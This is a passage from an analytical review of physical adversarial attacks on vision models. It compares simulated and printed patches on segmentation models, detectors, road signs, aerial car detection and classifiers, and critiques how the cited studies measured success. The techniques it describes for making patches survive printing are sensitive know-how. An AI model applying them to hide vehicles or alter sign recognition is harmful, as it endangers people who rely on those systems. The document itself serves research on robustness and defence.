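Shrestha and colleagues used their measurements of the gamut to test the common assumption that restricting an attack to printable colours weakens it. They made two kinds of decal with the same 17 recorded settings, such as size, target models and number of optimisation steps. One kind took its palette from the evenly spaced colour cube and the other from the measured chart. They call the permitted colours "inks", although these are finished colours and not the printer's actual inks. The median distance from a decal's colours to the nearest colour the printer could make was 8.0 CIEDE2000 units for the colour-cube decal and zero for the measured-ink decal.

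The optimisation starts from random choices, so two runs with the same settings give different decals. Shrestha and colleagues therefore made three decals of each kind, each from a different random seed, and tested all six on rendered images of three vehicles not used to make them. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the three seeds, next to the failure rate caused by an ordinary decal of the same size. Net success is the attack success rate minus the ordinary decal's rate. The ordinary decal's rate is the same for both kinds, so the difference column also gives the difference in net success. CLIPSeg takes a text prompt, while the six closed-set models above it in the table choose from a fixed list of classes.

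| Victim model | Ordinary decal | Colour-cube inks | Measured inks | Difference | Do all three seeds agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | No |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | No |
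| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.326 | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.370 | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122 | Yes |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002 | No |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007 | Barely |
| FCOS (detector) | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010 | Yes |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018 | Yes |

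"Yes" in the last column means every decal of one kind did better than every decal of the other. The differences come from unrounded rates, so a few are 0.001 off from what you get by subtracting the rounded rates in the table.

The measured inks raised net success on three of the six closed-set segmentation models and lowered it for both CLIPSeg prompts and on two of the four detectors. On the remaining models, three seeds were too few to show whether the inks raised or lowered it. For a single model, agreement across three seeds is weak evidence by itself, because it would happen by chance one time in ten if the inks made no difference. But on DeepLabv3-R101 and on CLIPSeg with the prompt "a car", the difference was more than 12 times the typical variation between seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

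The gain on SegFormer-B2 is only half a percentage point. The gain on DeepLabv3-R101 is large, but that model found only 27% of the vehicles well enough for an attack to count, compared with 85–88% for FCN-R50 and SegFormer-B2. On the detectors, neither kind of adversarial decal had much more effect than an ordinary decal.

All of these rates come from simulation, where the colour-cube decal keeps colours that the printer can't make. On CLIPSeg with the prompt "a car", the colour-cube decal had a success rate of 0.553, compared with 0.434 for the measured-ink decal, which uses only printable colours. On DeepLabv3-R101, the colour-cube decal had the lower rate, 0.655 compared with 0.775. Ignoring the printer's gamut therefore doesn't always overstate an attack's success. How the colour-cube decal would perform once printed is unknown, because the printer would replace the colours it can't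 make, and the small printed trial that followed used only the measured-ink decal.

### Why did the printable colours help?

The natural explanation is that a printable palette is duller and leads to simpler patterns. The camera loses fine detail at a distance anyway, so an optimiser restricted to such a palette might waste less of its search on that detail. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on SegFormer-B0 with eleven more decals that differed only in palette. An asterisk marks the measured palette, which has eight colours.

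| What they changed | Palettes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average chroma, with eight colours | 16.4, 32.8*, 47.7, 58.6 | 0.103, 0.151*, 0.146, 0.142 |
| Number of colours, at similar chroma | 3, 5, 8*, 16, 32 | 0.110, 0.119, 0.151*, 0.107, 0.126 |
| Hues, redrawn at random | A, B, C | 0.035, 0.113, 0.136 |

Duller colours do not appear to explain the advantage. The two most vivid palettes, one with an average chroma above the colour cube's 54.6 and one below it, did about as well as the measured palette. Only the palette with half the measured chroma was clearly weaker. The number of colours made no consistent difference.

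Changing the hues had the largest effect. The three random palettes had as many colours as the measured one and were built to match its lightness and chroma, but success ranged from 0.035 to 0.136, a spread three times the variation between seeds. The particular colours seem to matter more than their number or vividness. This would also explain why the vivid palettes worked, since making them did not change the hues.

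It is unknown why these hues suit this model. Shrestha and colleagues made only one decal per palette and estimate that differences below about 0.04 could be due to the seed. Differences that small in the table are therefore unreliable, but the gap between random palettes A and C is larger. None of the ten alternatives beat the measured palette, which could mean that the printer's colours are unusually good for attacking SegFormer-B0, or that ten alternatives are too few to find a better one. If the hues do determine the result, a printer with a different gamut could easily reverse it.

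An attack can also become much less successful when it must be printable and meet other limits. In a separate comparison on SegFormer-B0, with smaller decals, Shrestha and colleagues removed fine detail, encouraged flat areas of colour, restricted the palette and kept the pattern close to an ordinary design. Success fell from 0.042 with no limits to 0.001 with all four. They applied the limits together, so the palette's share of the drop is unknown.

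### Coloured light and coloured pixels

Even a print with perfect colours would look different under different light. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested whether software can reproduce such changes. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person indoors, and printed a patch on ordinary paper. The patch was meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting objects anywhere in the scene. They varied one condition at a time, both with the real patch in front of a camera and in software, and measured mean average precision (average precision averaged over the kinds of object).

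Rotation and size affected the patch similarly in both tests. It kept working when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but stopped working when turned more than about 20 degrees in its own plane, like a steering wheel. Larger patches worked better. The digital patch was stronger than the printed one throughout, so a tester could have used the simulation to learn which rotations weaken the patch, but not to predict how well the print would work at any given angle.

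In software, the patch worked equally well across the whole brightness range, but in the room it stopped working in strong light, where YOLOv3 scored as well as it did with no patch. Dimming the room had little effect. Schack and colleagues had fixed the camera's exposure time to imitate overexposure, so the brightest areas reached the sensor's maximum and different colours all came out the same. A simulation could imitate this by capping pixel values at the right level, but that level depends on the camera and its settings.

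The hue test used a coloured lamp to light the room. The printed patch failed when the lamp's hue was between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, which covers blue and purple. Shifting the image's hue in software caused only slight disturbances, between 150 and 200 degrees. The sensor equation explains why the results can differ. Under a blue lamp, a red area has little red light to reflect, so it turns dark. A hue shift in software changes the area's colour but keeps most of its brightness, so the contrast within the pattern remains.

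To find a better digital match, Schack and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict, from a photograph taken under coloured light, the changes of hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that would make an ordinary photograph of the scene match it. In one matched example, YOLOv3's mean average precision was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the digital version, so the simulation made the attack look much more powerful than it was.

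They conclude that colour transformations can't fully capture what a coloured lamp does. The physics supports this, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears from the numbers. The network learned from only 23 photographs, and it may have chosen poor settings when better ones existed. Searching directly for the best four values for each photograph would have been a fairer test. Part of the gap between 0.40 and 0.14 may also come from something other than hue, since the digital patch was already stronger in the rotation and size tests.

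They also ran two tests in software that removed information from the image. Heavy blurring stopped the patch from influencing the detections, and it had an effect only when enough detail remained. Reducing the number of colours barely changed how the digital patch compared with a simulated printed one. This fits Shrestha and colleagues' finding that the number of colours in a palette matters little, although the two studies used different models and patches.

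### Training a network to imitate a printer

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* concludes from its sticker results that attackers must develop patches in the physical world, which it does with a projector. The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the experiment didn't try to model the printer. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) tried to model it in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*. They trained a network on examples to learn the whole change from file to scan, without separate formulas for ink, paper and lamp.

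They used pictures of faces that one Kyocera laser printer had printed and one scanner had captured, and cut 100 of these, with their original files, into small squares. On these they trained two simulators. One, called Pix2Pix, learns from matched pairs, in which $x$ is a square of the file and $y$ is the same square in the scan. A generator $G$ turns $x$ into an imitation scan, while a second network, the discriminator $D$, tries to tell imitations from real scans. Training looks for

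$$G^*=\arg\min_G\Big[\max_D \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(G,D)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\lVert y-G(x)\rVert_1\Big].$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is high when the discriminator can spot the imitations, so the generator lowers it by making them more convincing. The other term is the average pixel difference between the imitation and the real scan, weighted by $\lambda$. Matched pairs have to line up exactly, but paper never lies perfectly straight in a scanner, so Purnekar and colleagues aligned the squares by software and skipped those that were hard to align or differed greatly from the file. This probably made the simulator slightly understate the changes caused by printing, because the skipped squares may have included some that printing had changed most.

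The other simulator, a CycleGAN, doesn't need matching pairs of files and scans. It trains one generator to turn files into scans and another to turn scans back into files, and penalises differences between the original picture and the one that has passed through both generators. Purnekar and colleagues added random noise to the input of both simulators because they would otherwise return the same output every time for the same file, which no real printer does.

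The simulators were checked by comparing their imitation scans with real ones, using two standard scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods, and is 1 for identical images. Pix2Pix scored 0.84 and the CycleGAN 0.87. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images, using features that a trained network extracts from them, and is 0 if the features have the same statistics in both. Pix2Pix scored 47 and the CycleGAN 45.

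Those numbers are hard to interpret because Purnekar and colleagues don't report the same scores for the unprinted files against the scans. If the files already had an SSIM of 0.80, a simulator that reached 0.87 would have reproduced only a modest part of the change caused by printing and scanning. They also don't compare two real scans of the same file, which would show how high a perfect simulator could score.

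They also tested whether attacks made with the simulators still work after printing on a real printer, using a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document. This classifier is hard to fool because the attacker has to print the altered image on the same machine, which adds the machine's traces again. In a test of 20 reprinted documents with one standard attack method, the classifier attributed 10% to the wrong printer when the attack was made without random transformations, 25% with ordinary ones such as changes in rotation and brightness, and 70% when the transformations included the simulators. Before printing, all three versions had fooled the classifier on at least 96% of the image squares, so these differences were almost impossible to predict from the digital scores.

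In a second experiment, they altered the number plates in photographs of cars, printed the photographs and took pictures of the prints with a phone. The attack still hid the plate in 11 of 19 eligible images (57.89%) without the simulator and in 14 of 19 (73.68%) with it, a difference of only three images.

The improvement could come from stronger attacks rather than accurate simulators, because Purnekar and colleagues also let the attacks change the images more when they used the simulators. In the document experiment, they raised the limit on the change to any pixel from 0.15 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stronger pattern would be more likely to survive printing even if the simulator were poor. Running the attacks with and without the simulators at the same limit would separate the two causes.

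None of these checks establishes whether the simulator could replace the printer in a test. A classifier can label two scans differently even when their SSIM is high, because adversarial patterns exploit small differences. To find out whether the simulator is an adequate replacement, the tester would pass the same altered images through both and compare the victim model's outputs for each image.

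## Distance, viewing angle and resolution

Purnekar and colleagues trained their simulators on scans, in which every print lies flat at the same distance from the sensor. In the street, the camera's distance and viewing angle vary, and they determine how much of a pattern reaches the model.

Software can at least reproduce the outline of a flat patch seen at an angle. When a flat surface tilts away from the camera by an angle $\theta$, it looks narrower in the direction of the tilt by a factor of about $\cos\theta$, an effect called foreshortening. At 60 degrees, a square patch looks half as wide as it is tall, and its near edge looks slightly longer than its far edge. A perspective warp produces this shape by moving the patch's four corners to where a camera would see them and stretching the picture to fit. Resizing the image isn't enough, because it shrinks both directions equally. Software's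 ability to reproduce the outline may explain why tilting a patch had similar effects in software and in print in the indoor tests by Schack and colleagues. It also answers part of Yuan and Zhang's objection to patches that keep facing the camera in an oblique scene.

A simulated patch with the correct outline can still differ from a photographed one. A branch or a lamp post may hide part of a real patch, and a curved surface turns part of it out of sight. Warping the simulated patch leaves its colours unchanged, so it can't reproduce uneven gloss or shadow. A patch pasted into a blurred photograph also stays sharp unless the tester blurs it to match.

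Software also doesn't always average the pattern when it shrinks a patch, as a camera's sensor does. A common method, bilinear interpolation, calculates each new pixel from only the four nearest cells of the original. If the patch shrinks to a seventh of its width, each new pixel covers about 50 cells, and the method ignores most of them. A camera would record a fine black-and-white chequerboard as grey, but the software could turn it into a coarse pattern that wasn't in the file. Averaging the cells before shrinking the patch avoids this.

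### How much of a pattern fits in one pixel

Shrestha and colleagues use a simple formula for how much fine detail a camera loses. It calls the cells of the digital pattern texels, to distinguish them from the pixels of the photograph. If the pattern has $R$ texels across a printed width of $s$ metres, and each image pixel covers $g$ metres of the scene, the number of texels across one image pixel is

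$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}.$$

Shrestha and colleagues use a car-roof decal with 256 texels across 2 metres and assume that each image pixel covers 0.056 metres. Each pixel then spans $\rho = 256\times0.056/2 = 7.17$ texels in each direction and averages a block of about 51. A camera needs at least one pixel for each light or dark stripe, so it would lose any stripe narrower than about seven texels. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern by a matching amount while optimising it, so that it doesn't depend on detail the camera couldn't record.

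The simulated camera has a resolution of 0.056 metres per pixel at a height of about 40 metres. $\rho$ would be 3.6 at 20 metres and 10.8 at 60 metres. The table shows how often the measured-ink decal made SegFormer-B0 miss a vehicle in rendered views from almost directly overhead. The pixel widths are calculated from the camera's focal length.

| Camera height | Decal's width in the image | Eligible views | Attack success rate |
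|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75–47 pixels | 68 | 0.691 |
| 30–40 m | 47–36 pixels | 55 | 0.182 |
| 40–50 m | 36–28 pixels | 60 | 0.067 |
| 50–63 m | 28–23 pixels | 55 | 0.036 |

An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the drop in the success rate came from the optimised pattern becoming less effective. The last two rates are based on only four and two successes, too few to tell the rates apart. The high rate in the top row is also uncertain, because the test used three vehicles and their results differed most at the lowest heights.

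The decline is consistent with Shrestha and colleagues' formula, as they say, but lost detail doesn't seem to explain the largest drop, from 0.691 to 0.182, which happens below 40 metres. They had already blurred the pattern to suit a camera at about that height, so there should have been little finer detail left to lose. A neural network can also respond differently to a pattern just because it covers fewer pixels, even if every part of it is still visible.

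Success also fell as the camera moved away from overhead, from 0.289 within 10 degrees of vertical to 0.172 at 20 to 30 degrees and 0.040 at 40 to 50 degrees. Beyond 60 degrees, the decal failed in all 80 eligible views. Foreshortening is only one of the causes. The simulated camera stayed at a set height as it moved to the side, so it also got farther from the car. At a height of 20 metres and an angle of 60 degrees, the camera is 40 metres away, and the decal covers about 36 by 18 pixels instead of the 71 by 71 it would cover from directly above. The optimisation also used only views within 8 degrees of vertical. Separating these causes would require moving the camera along an arc at a constant distance from the car.

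Changes in lighting mattered less, with success between 0.108 and 0.174 at three times of day. The four detectors showed no clear decline with angle, but the decal had little effect on them to begin with.

### The dispute over stop signs

A stop sign appears at many sizes in a car's camera images as the car approaches. In *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that this variation protects the car. They photographed printed adversarial images from different distances and angles, and the network identified most of the photographs correctly. An altered sign might therefore fool the network at one point on the approach, but the network would identify it correctly in most other frames.

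The attacks in that test had not been optimised for changes of viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues addressed this the same year with expectation over transformation (EOT), and their printed turtle was given the wrong label from most of the viewpoints they photographed. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then applied the idea to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), using printed posters and black-and-white stickers tested from various distances and angles. They optimised the patterns over real photographs of the signs as well as computed transformations. Du, Chen and colleagues object in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) that this burdens an attacker, who has to print the unaltered sign and photograph it repeatedly to make one adversarial sign.

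The replies refuted the reassuring title by showing that a pattern can survive changes of viewpoint if someone optimises it for them. They didn't show that it survives every change a driver would meet. In the flat-image test by Athalye and colleagues, the largest version was only about 1.6 times the size of the smallest, whereas a sign looks six times as large from 10 metres as it does from 60.

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2018) examines, for segmentation models, the effect of transformations that the attack wasn't optimised for. Shrestha and colleagues cite it for the finding that a model's vulnerability depends partly on whether it processes the image at several scales. Such a model resizes the image internally, so an attack has to work at different scales even when the camera doesn't move.

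### Photographs by volunteers

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) used photographs taken by 20 volunteers, who chose their own viewpoints. The researchers printed 60 patches, each ten inches across, on matte card. Each volunteer took three patches to at least five public places and photographed them with a phone from various distances and angles, for a total of 1,011 photographs across all volunteers.

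Braunegg and colleagues made 20 patches for each of three detectors, each meant to make the detector report an object that wasn't there, such as a cat or a suitcase. They used EOT with every in-plane rotation and with sizes from 5% to 50% of the image. They counted an attack as successful if the detector drew a box over the patch with a confidence above 0.3, and separately reported how often the box had the attacker's chosen label. To avoid counting real objects behind the patch, such as a bench, they ignored boxes more than twice the patch's size.

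They also pasted each patch into 15 ordinary photographs. They treat the results as an "upper threshold of performance", which real-world effects can only reduce. The left and right columns below give their results for patches tested on the detector each was made for. The middle column uses the digital success rates for small, medium and large patches to estimate the digital score for the mix of patch sizes in the volunteers' photographs.

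| Detector and required label | Digital | Digital, at the photographs' mix of sizes | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, chosen label | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| SSD, chosen label | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| RetinaNet, chosen label | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN, any label | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| SSD, any label | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| RetinaNet, any label | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Patch size matters so much because the volunteers mostly stood well back. The patch filled less than a tenth of the image in 947 of the 1,011 photographs, but in only 310 of the 900 digital images. When success requires the chosen label, this difference accounts for most or all of the apparent gap between digital and photographed scores. On SSD, for example, matching the sizes lowers the digital score from 0.23 to 0.06, which equals the photographed score. When any label counts as success, most of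 the gap remains.

Even the middle column compares patches of somewhat different sizes. The "small" digital patches filled 5% to 10% of the image, while a typical photographed patch filled about 2%. Size could therefore explain some of the remaining gap under the any-label rule.

Printed patches sometimes succeeded more often than digital ones, so a digital score isn't always an upper limit. Small Faster R-CNN patches produced their chosen label in 7% of digital images and 15% of photographs, even though the photographed ones were usually smaller. Patches made for SSD and tested on Faster R-CNN also succeeded more often in photographs overall (14%, compared with 8% in digital images). These differences are less certain than the number of photographs suggests, because repeated pictures of the same few patches aren't independent. Printed patches can score higher because a digital score is an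 average over the images the tester happened to choose. Random photographs may contain other objects that interfere with a pasted patch's effect on the detector, and the volunteers may have put the printed patches in places where they worked better.

The evidence on angle is weaker. Nobody measured it during the shoot, so three annotators judged each photograph by eye. Patches made for Faster R-CNN and tested on it produced the chosen label 21% of the time when they faced the camera, 16% at 5 to 45 degrees and never beyond 45 degrees. Some decline is to be expected, because Braunegg and colleagues did not include this kind of slant when optimising the patches. They also report that steeply angled patches did best when any label counted as a success, but only 15 of all the photographs show such an angle. The detectors often labelled these patches as kites or umbrellas, and might give an ordinary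 bright disc seen from the side the same labels. The photographs included no unoptimised patch to check this, and there was no digital test of the same angles.

### Patches fitted to real road signs

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) tried to combine the variety of real photographs with the convenience of software. They used 8,433 street photographs from around the world, showing 14,651 traffic signs, and calculated how a patch on each sign would have looked from the camera's position.

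Software fits a polygon or an ellipse to the sign's outline and picks four reference points, such as the corners of a square sign. Matching these points to a standard front view of the sign gives the perspective warp for the patch. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get a simpler warp that can slant the patch but can't make its far edge look smaller. Hingun and colleagues checked all the fits by eye and corrected the errors.

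The lighting comes from the sign's own pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel value $P$ of the patch becomes

$$P'=\alpha P+\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the value that 20% of the sign's pixel values fall below, and $\alpha$ is the difference between that value and the one that 80% fall below. If those two values are 0.15 and 0.65, black in the patch becomes 0.15, a dark grey, and white becomes 0.65. A patch on a dim sign therefore looks dim. But the same two numbers apply to the whole patch and to all three colour channels, so the method can't reproduce a shadow across half the sign or the tint of a coloured lamp.

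To test the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch, and then digitally drew the patch onto the photographs without one. The best lighting method left a typical error of 0.11 in the pixel values, or about 28 levels out of 255. They compared the corners and colours of the 44 printed patches with those of the drawn ones, but not how a detector responded to them. In REAP's main results, the signs and streets come from real photographs, but software added every patch. Some later papers nevertheless class REAP with collections of real captures.

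The main comparison is therefore between two simulations. In the simpler one, Hingun and colleagues put a patch on a clean drawing of a sign, rotated it by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at random into street photographs. With a patch ten inches square, the average success rate over 11 kinds of sign against the detector Faster R-CNN was 73.1% in this test and 39.2% in REAP. The rate fell from 88.6% to 38.9% for YOLOF and from 56.9% to 28.0% for DINO. The two tests also used different patches, because Hingun and colleagues optimised each set on the same kind of image they tested it on.

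"REAP: A Large-Scale Realistic Adversarial Patch Benchmark" concludes that success in the simple test doesn't predict success in REAP, and that even the ranking of the signs differs. Its figures support this only in part. In the simple test on Faster R-CNN, patches worked 98.8% of the time on circular signs and 99.9% on small diamonds, but in REAP they worked 26.2% and 89.1% of the time. However, patches did worst on upside-down triangles and large diamonds in both tests. Over the ten kinds of sign with both scores in the published table, the rank correlation is about 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. The simple test badly overstated success and couldn't separate signs that scored near 100%, but it did identify the signs that were hardest to attack.

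Hingun and colleagues then removed parts of the simulation one at a time. Without the lighting adjustment, the patches lowered mean AP by a further 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 17 on YOLOF, probably because an unadjusted patch has much stronger contrast than the sign beneath it. Replacing the perspective warp with simple resizing lowered mean AP by only another 3 points and 1 point, respectively. This small effect may not hold for other objects, because road signs face the traffic and a camera on the road sees most of them nearly front-on, where a warp and a resize give similar results. Simple resizing also kept each patch at the right size for its sign, so the comparison didn't test the effect of simulating the wrong distance.

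### Two tests from overhead

Two studies tested printed attacks from the air, under conditions that differed in almost every respect, and reached opposite conclusions. Hartnett and colleagues call their printed attacks "entirely ineffective" and suggest that the literature may overstate the threat. Du and colleagues, who printed patches to hide parked cars, report that the threat is real.

| | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
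|---|---|---|
| Camera | Drone, mostly at 122 m, with some descents | Tenth-floor balcony at 40 m; drone at 60 m |
| Target | A Jeep driving through a desert | Cars in one street and one car park |
| Print | Square on the roof, 1.22 m wide | Roof patch, 1.19 by 0.84 m, or three 3.2 m strips around the car |
| Images used to make the patches | Public collections of satellite, aircraft and drone pictures | 780 photographs of the same street, or 500 of the same car park |
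| Random changes during optimisation | None for seven of eight patches | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast, noise and weather |
| Detector | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3, trained on overhead pictures of cars |

In example photographs by Du and colleagues, the cars scored above 0.9 on the detector without a patch. With a printed patch on the roof, two of them scored 0.315 and 0.396. A third car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288 when it stood among the printed strips. The detector would miss all three at the 0.5 threshold that Du and colleagues used to find cars in the original photographs. These examples don't give a success rate, but the desert footage contained no such example.

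Distance is the most obvious reason for the different results. The width of the print on the Jeep was about 1% of its distance from the camera, compared with 2% for a roof patch in the car park and 3% for one in the street. With the same camera, Du and colleagues' patches would therefore span two or three times as many pixels. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, by den Hollander and colleagues (2020), also found that patches become less effective as the camera moves farther away, though only in digital tests.

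Du and colleagues also tested their patches in the places they were optimised for. This suits their scenario, in which the attacker picks one location and can photograph it in advance, but it makes the task easier than attacking a camera somewhere new. Hartnett and colleagues deliberately used models and patches that came from other kinds of scenery, because they think real systems often have to work in places unlike those in their training pictures. They also warn that their tests weren't comprehensive and that some of their judgements were qualitative. The two results are compatible if patches work mainly in scenes like the ones used to make them. Shrestha and colleagues report that a more recent paper, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a large gap between digital and physical effectiveness from the air.

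The size of the patch relative to the car may matter even more than its size in pixels. In the digital checks by Hartnett and colleagues, shrinking either the patch or the background stopped the attack, and both changes alter the patch's size relative to its surroundings. Flying lower doesn't change this relative size, because the Jeep and the print grow together in the picture. The four-foot prints failed at every height, as they would have if they were the wrong size for the Jeep. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling each digital patch during optimisation to roughly the size the print would have relative to a real car.

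## When the strongest attack on screen is not the strongest on paper

A simulation that exaggerates the strength of every attack can still be useful for choosing between them. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, digital patches lowered the detectors' confidence more than four times as much as the same patches did as stickers. If printing weakened every patch by the same factor, the best patch in software would still be the best when printed. The simulated ranking would then be enough to decide which of ten patches to print, or which attack to defend against first, but not to estimate how often an attack would work.

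The ranking can change when printing weakens some attacks more than others. Suppose attack A has an effect of $a$ in software and keeps a share $r_A$ of it in print, while a weaker attack B has an effect of $b$ and keeps a share $r_B$. A stays ahead only if $a\,r_A > b\,r_B$, which means

$$\frac{r_A}{r_B}>\frac{b}{a}.$$

If attack A is 10% stronger than attack B in simulation, it loses its lead in print when the share of its strength that survives printing is less than about 91% of B's share. If A is twice as strong, it loses its lead only when its share is less than half of B's. Small leads in simulation are therefore easy to lose in print, but researchers have also seen large ones disappear.

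### Three attacks in photographs

In the earliest printed test, by Kurakin and colleagues, the attacks' order of strength on screen was completely reversed on paper. They compared three attacks on Inception v3, a classifier for everyday photographs. Each attack adds faint noise to the whole image and can change a colour value only up to a fixed limit. The largest limit tested was 16 levels out of 255. The one-step attack calculates whether raising or lowering each value increases the model's error, then moves every value by the full limit in that direction. The basic iterative attack takes many steps of one level each and recalculates the directions at every step. The least-likely-class attack also takes small steps, but chooses them to push the model's output towards the label that had the lowest predicted probability for the original image.

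Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images in pairs on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. Codes in the corners of each sheet let software straighten the photograph and crop out the images. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page in ordinary indoor light, and deliberately left the distance, angle and lighting otherwise uncontrolled. They tested each combination of attack and limit on its own random set of 102 images. The table gives the results at the limit of 16 levels.

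| Images labelled correctly, % | One-step | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean files | 85.3 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| Attacked files | 36.3 | 28.4 | 1.0 |
| Photographs of clean prints | 79.8 | 72.9 | 71.1 |
| Photographs of attacked prints | 36.4 | 49.0 | 60.0 |

The least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on the files and the weakest in the photographs. Because the sets of images differed, it is fairer to compare how far each attack lowered accuracy from the clean score beside it. In the order of the table, the drops were 49.0, 53.0 and 78.4 points on the files and 43.4, 23.9 and 11.1 points in the photographs. The one-step attack kept 89% of its effect and the least-likely-class attack kept 14%, so the least-likely-class attack had the smaller effect in the photographs even though its effect on the files was 60% larger. At the three smaller limits, the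 least-likely-class attack again had the lowest accuracy on the files and the highest in the photographs.

### The destruction rate

To measure how much of an attack a transformation removes, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate. For image $k$, let $c_k$ be 1 if the model labels the clean file correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let $a_k$ be the same for the attacked file, and $t_k$ for the attacked file after a transformation such as printing and photographing. Then

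$$d=\frac{\sum_k c_k(1-a_k)\,t_k}{\sum_k c_k(1-a_k)}.$$

Among the images on which the attack worked in software, the destruction rate is the share that the model labels correctly again after the transformation. At the limit of 16 levels, photography destroyed 12.5% of the one-step attacks, 40.4% of the basic iterative ones and 72.2% of the least-likely-class ones.

The rate is calculated from changes in individual images, so it can detect changes that cancel out in the totals. Accuracy under the one-step attack was almost identical in the files and the photographs, at 36.3% and 36.4%. But the model correctly classified the photographs of an eighth of the images that had fooled it as files, so roughly the same number of other images must have gone from right to wrong when photographed.

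An attack with a low destruction rate can still be weak, because the rate leaves out how often the attack worked before photography. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 files and photography destroys 10% of those successes, while a second fools it on all 100 and photography destroys half. The first attack has the lower destruction rate but keeps only 36 successes, while the second keeps 50.

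The rate also counts mistakes that the camera would have caused anyway as successes for the attack. With a limit of 4 levels, photography destroyed 90.3% of the least-likely-class attacks. Most of the remaining failures were probably ordinary errors on a blurry photograph, because the model labelled 75.8% of the attacked photographs correctly, almost the same as the 76.8% for clean ones. Counting only images whose clean photograph the model labels correctly would remove most of this problem.

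### Would a better simulation have predicted the reversal?

Kurakin and colleagues also used software to make five kinds of change to 1,000 attacked images: contrast, brightness, blur, random noise and JPEG compression. The one-step attack survived these best and the least-likely-class attack worst, as in the photographs. Simple transformations therefore showed which attack was most fragile, even though the unaltered files gave the wrong order of strength.

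Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks, whereas blur, noise and compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks. A tester who varied only brightness and contrast would have concluded that all three attacks were robust. The ranking's agreement with the photographs is encouraging, but three attacks can be ranked in only six ways, so it could be luck.

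They explain the reversal by arguing that iterative attacks use subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. The blur results support this, since blur removes fine detail. But the attacks also differed in how much they changed the image. The one-step attack moves every pixel value by the full limit, while the iterative attacks often stop short of it, so the one-step attack added more noise in total under the same limit. Finding out whether the fineness of the pattern or the amount of noise matters would require comparing the attacks at the same average change per pixel.

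Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether attacks were more likely to survive printing and photography if the attacker printed only images that had worked convincingly on screen. They selected images that the model labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, with a confidence of at least 0.8. This selection lowered the destruction rate for the one-step attack at all four limits but raised it for both iterative attacks at all four. With the basic iterative attack at 16 levels, photography destroyed 60.0% of the selected attacks, compared with 40.4% of those on random images.

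Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through delicate adjustments between pixels, which are lost when the picture is photographed. The selected pictures may also have been easier to recognise, which could help the model recover the correct label. For the basic iterative attack, the model labelled 93.3% of the clean photographs correctly in the selected set, compared with 72.9% in the random set. Either way, high confidence on the digital file was a poor predictor of success in print. In DARTS, Sitawarin and colleagues instead chose road signs by their success after random transformations.

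### Six attacks on ballot images

Ten years later, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* reported a much larger comparison of this kind. Kamal, Eada and colleagues attacked four models that classify ballot bubbles as blank or filled. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks, which detect small patterns across an image. CaiT is a transformer, which compares different parts of the image with one another. The fourth model is a support vector machine (SVM) that simply adds up weighted pixel values. The team printed and scanned 144,000 attacked images, 1,000 for each combination of model, attack and attack strength.

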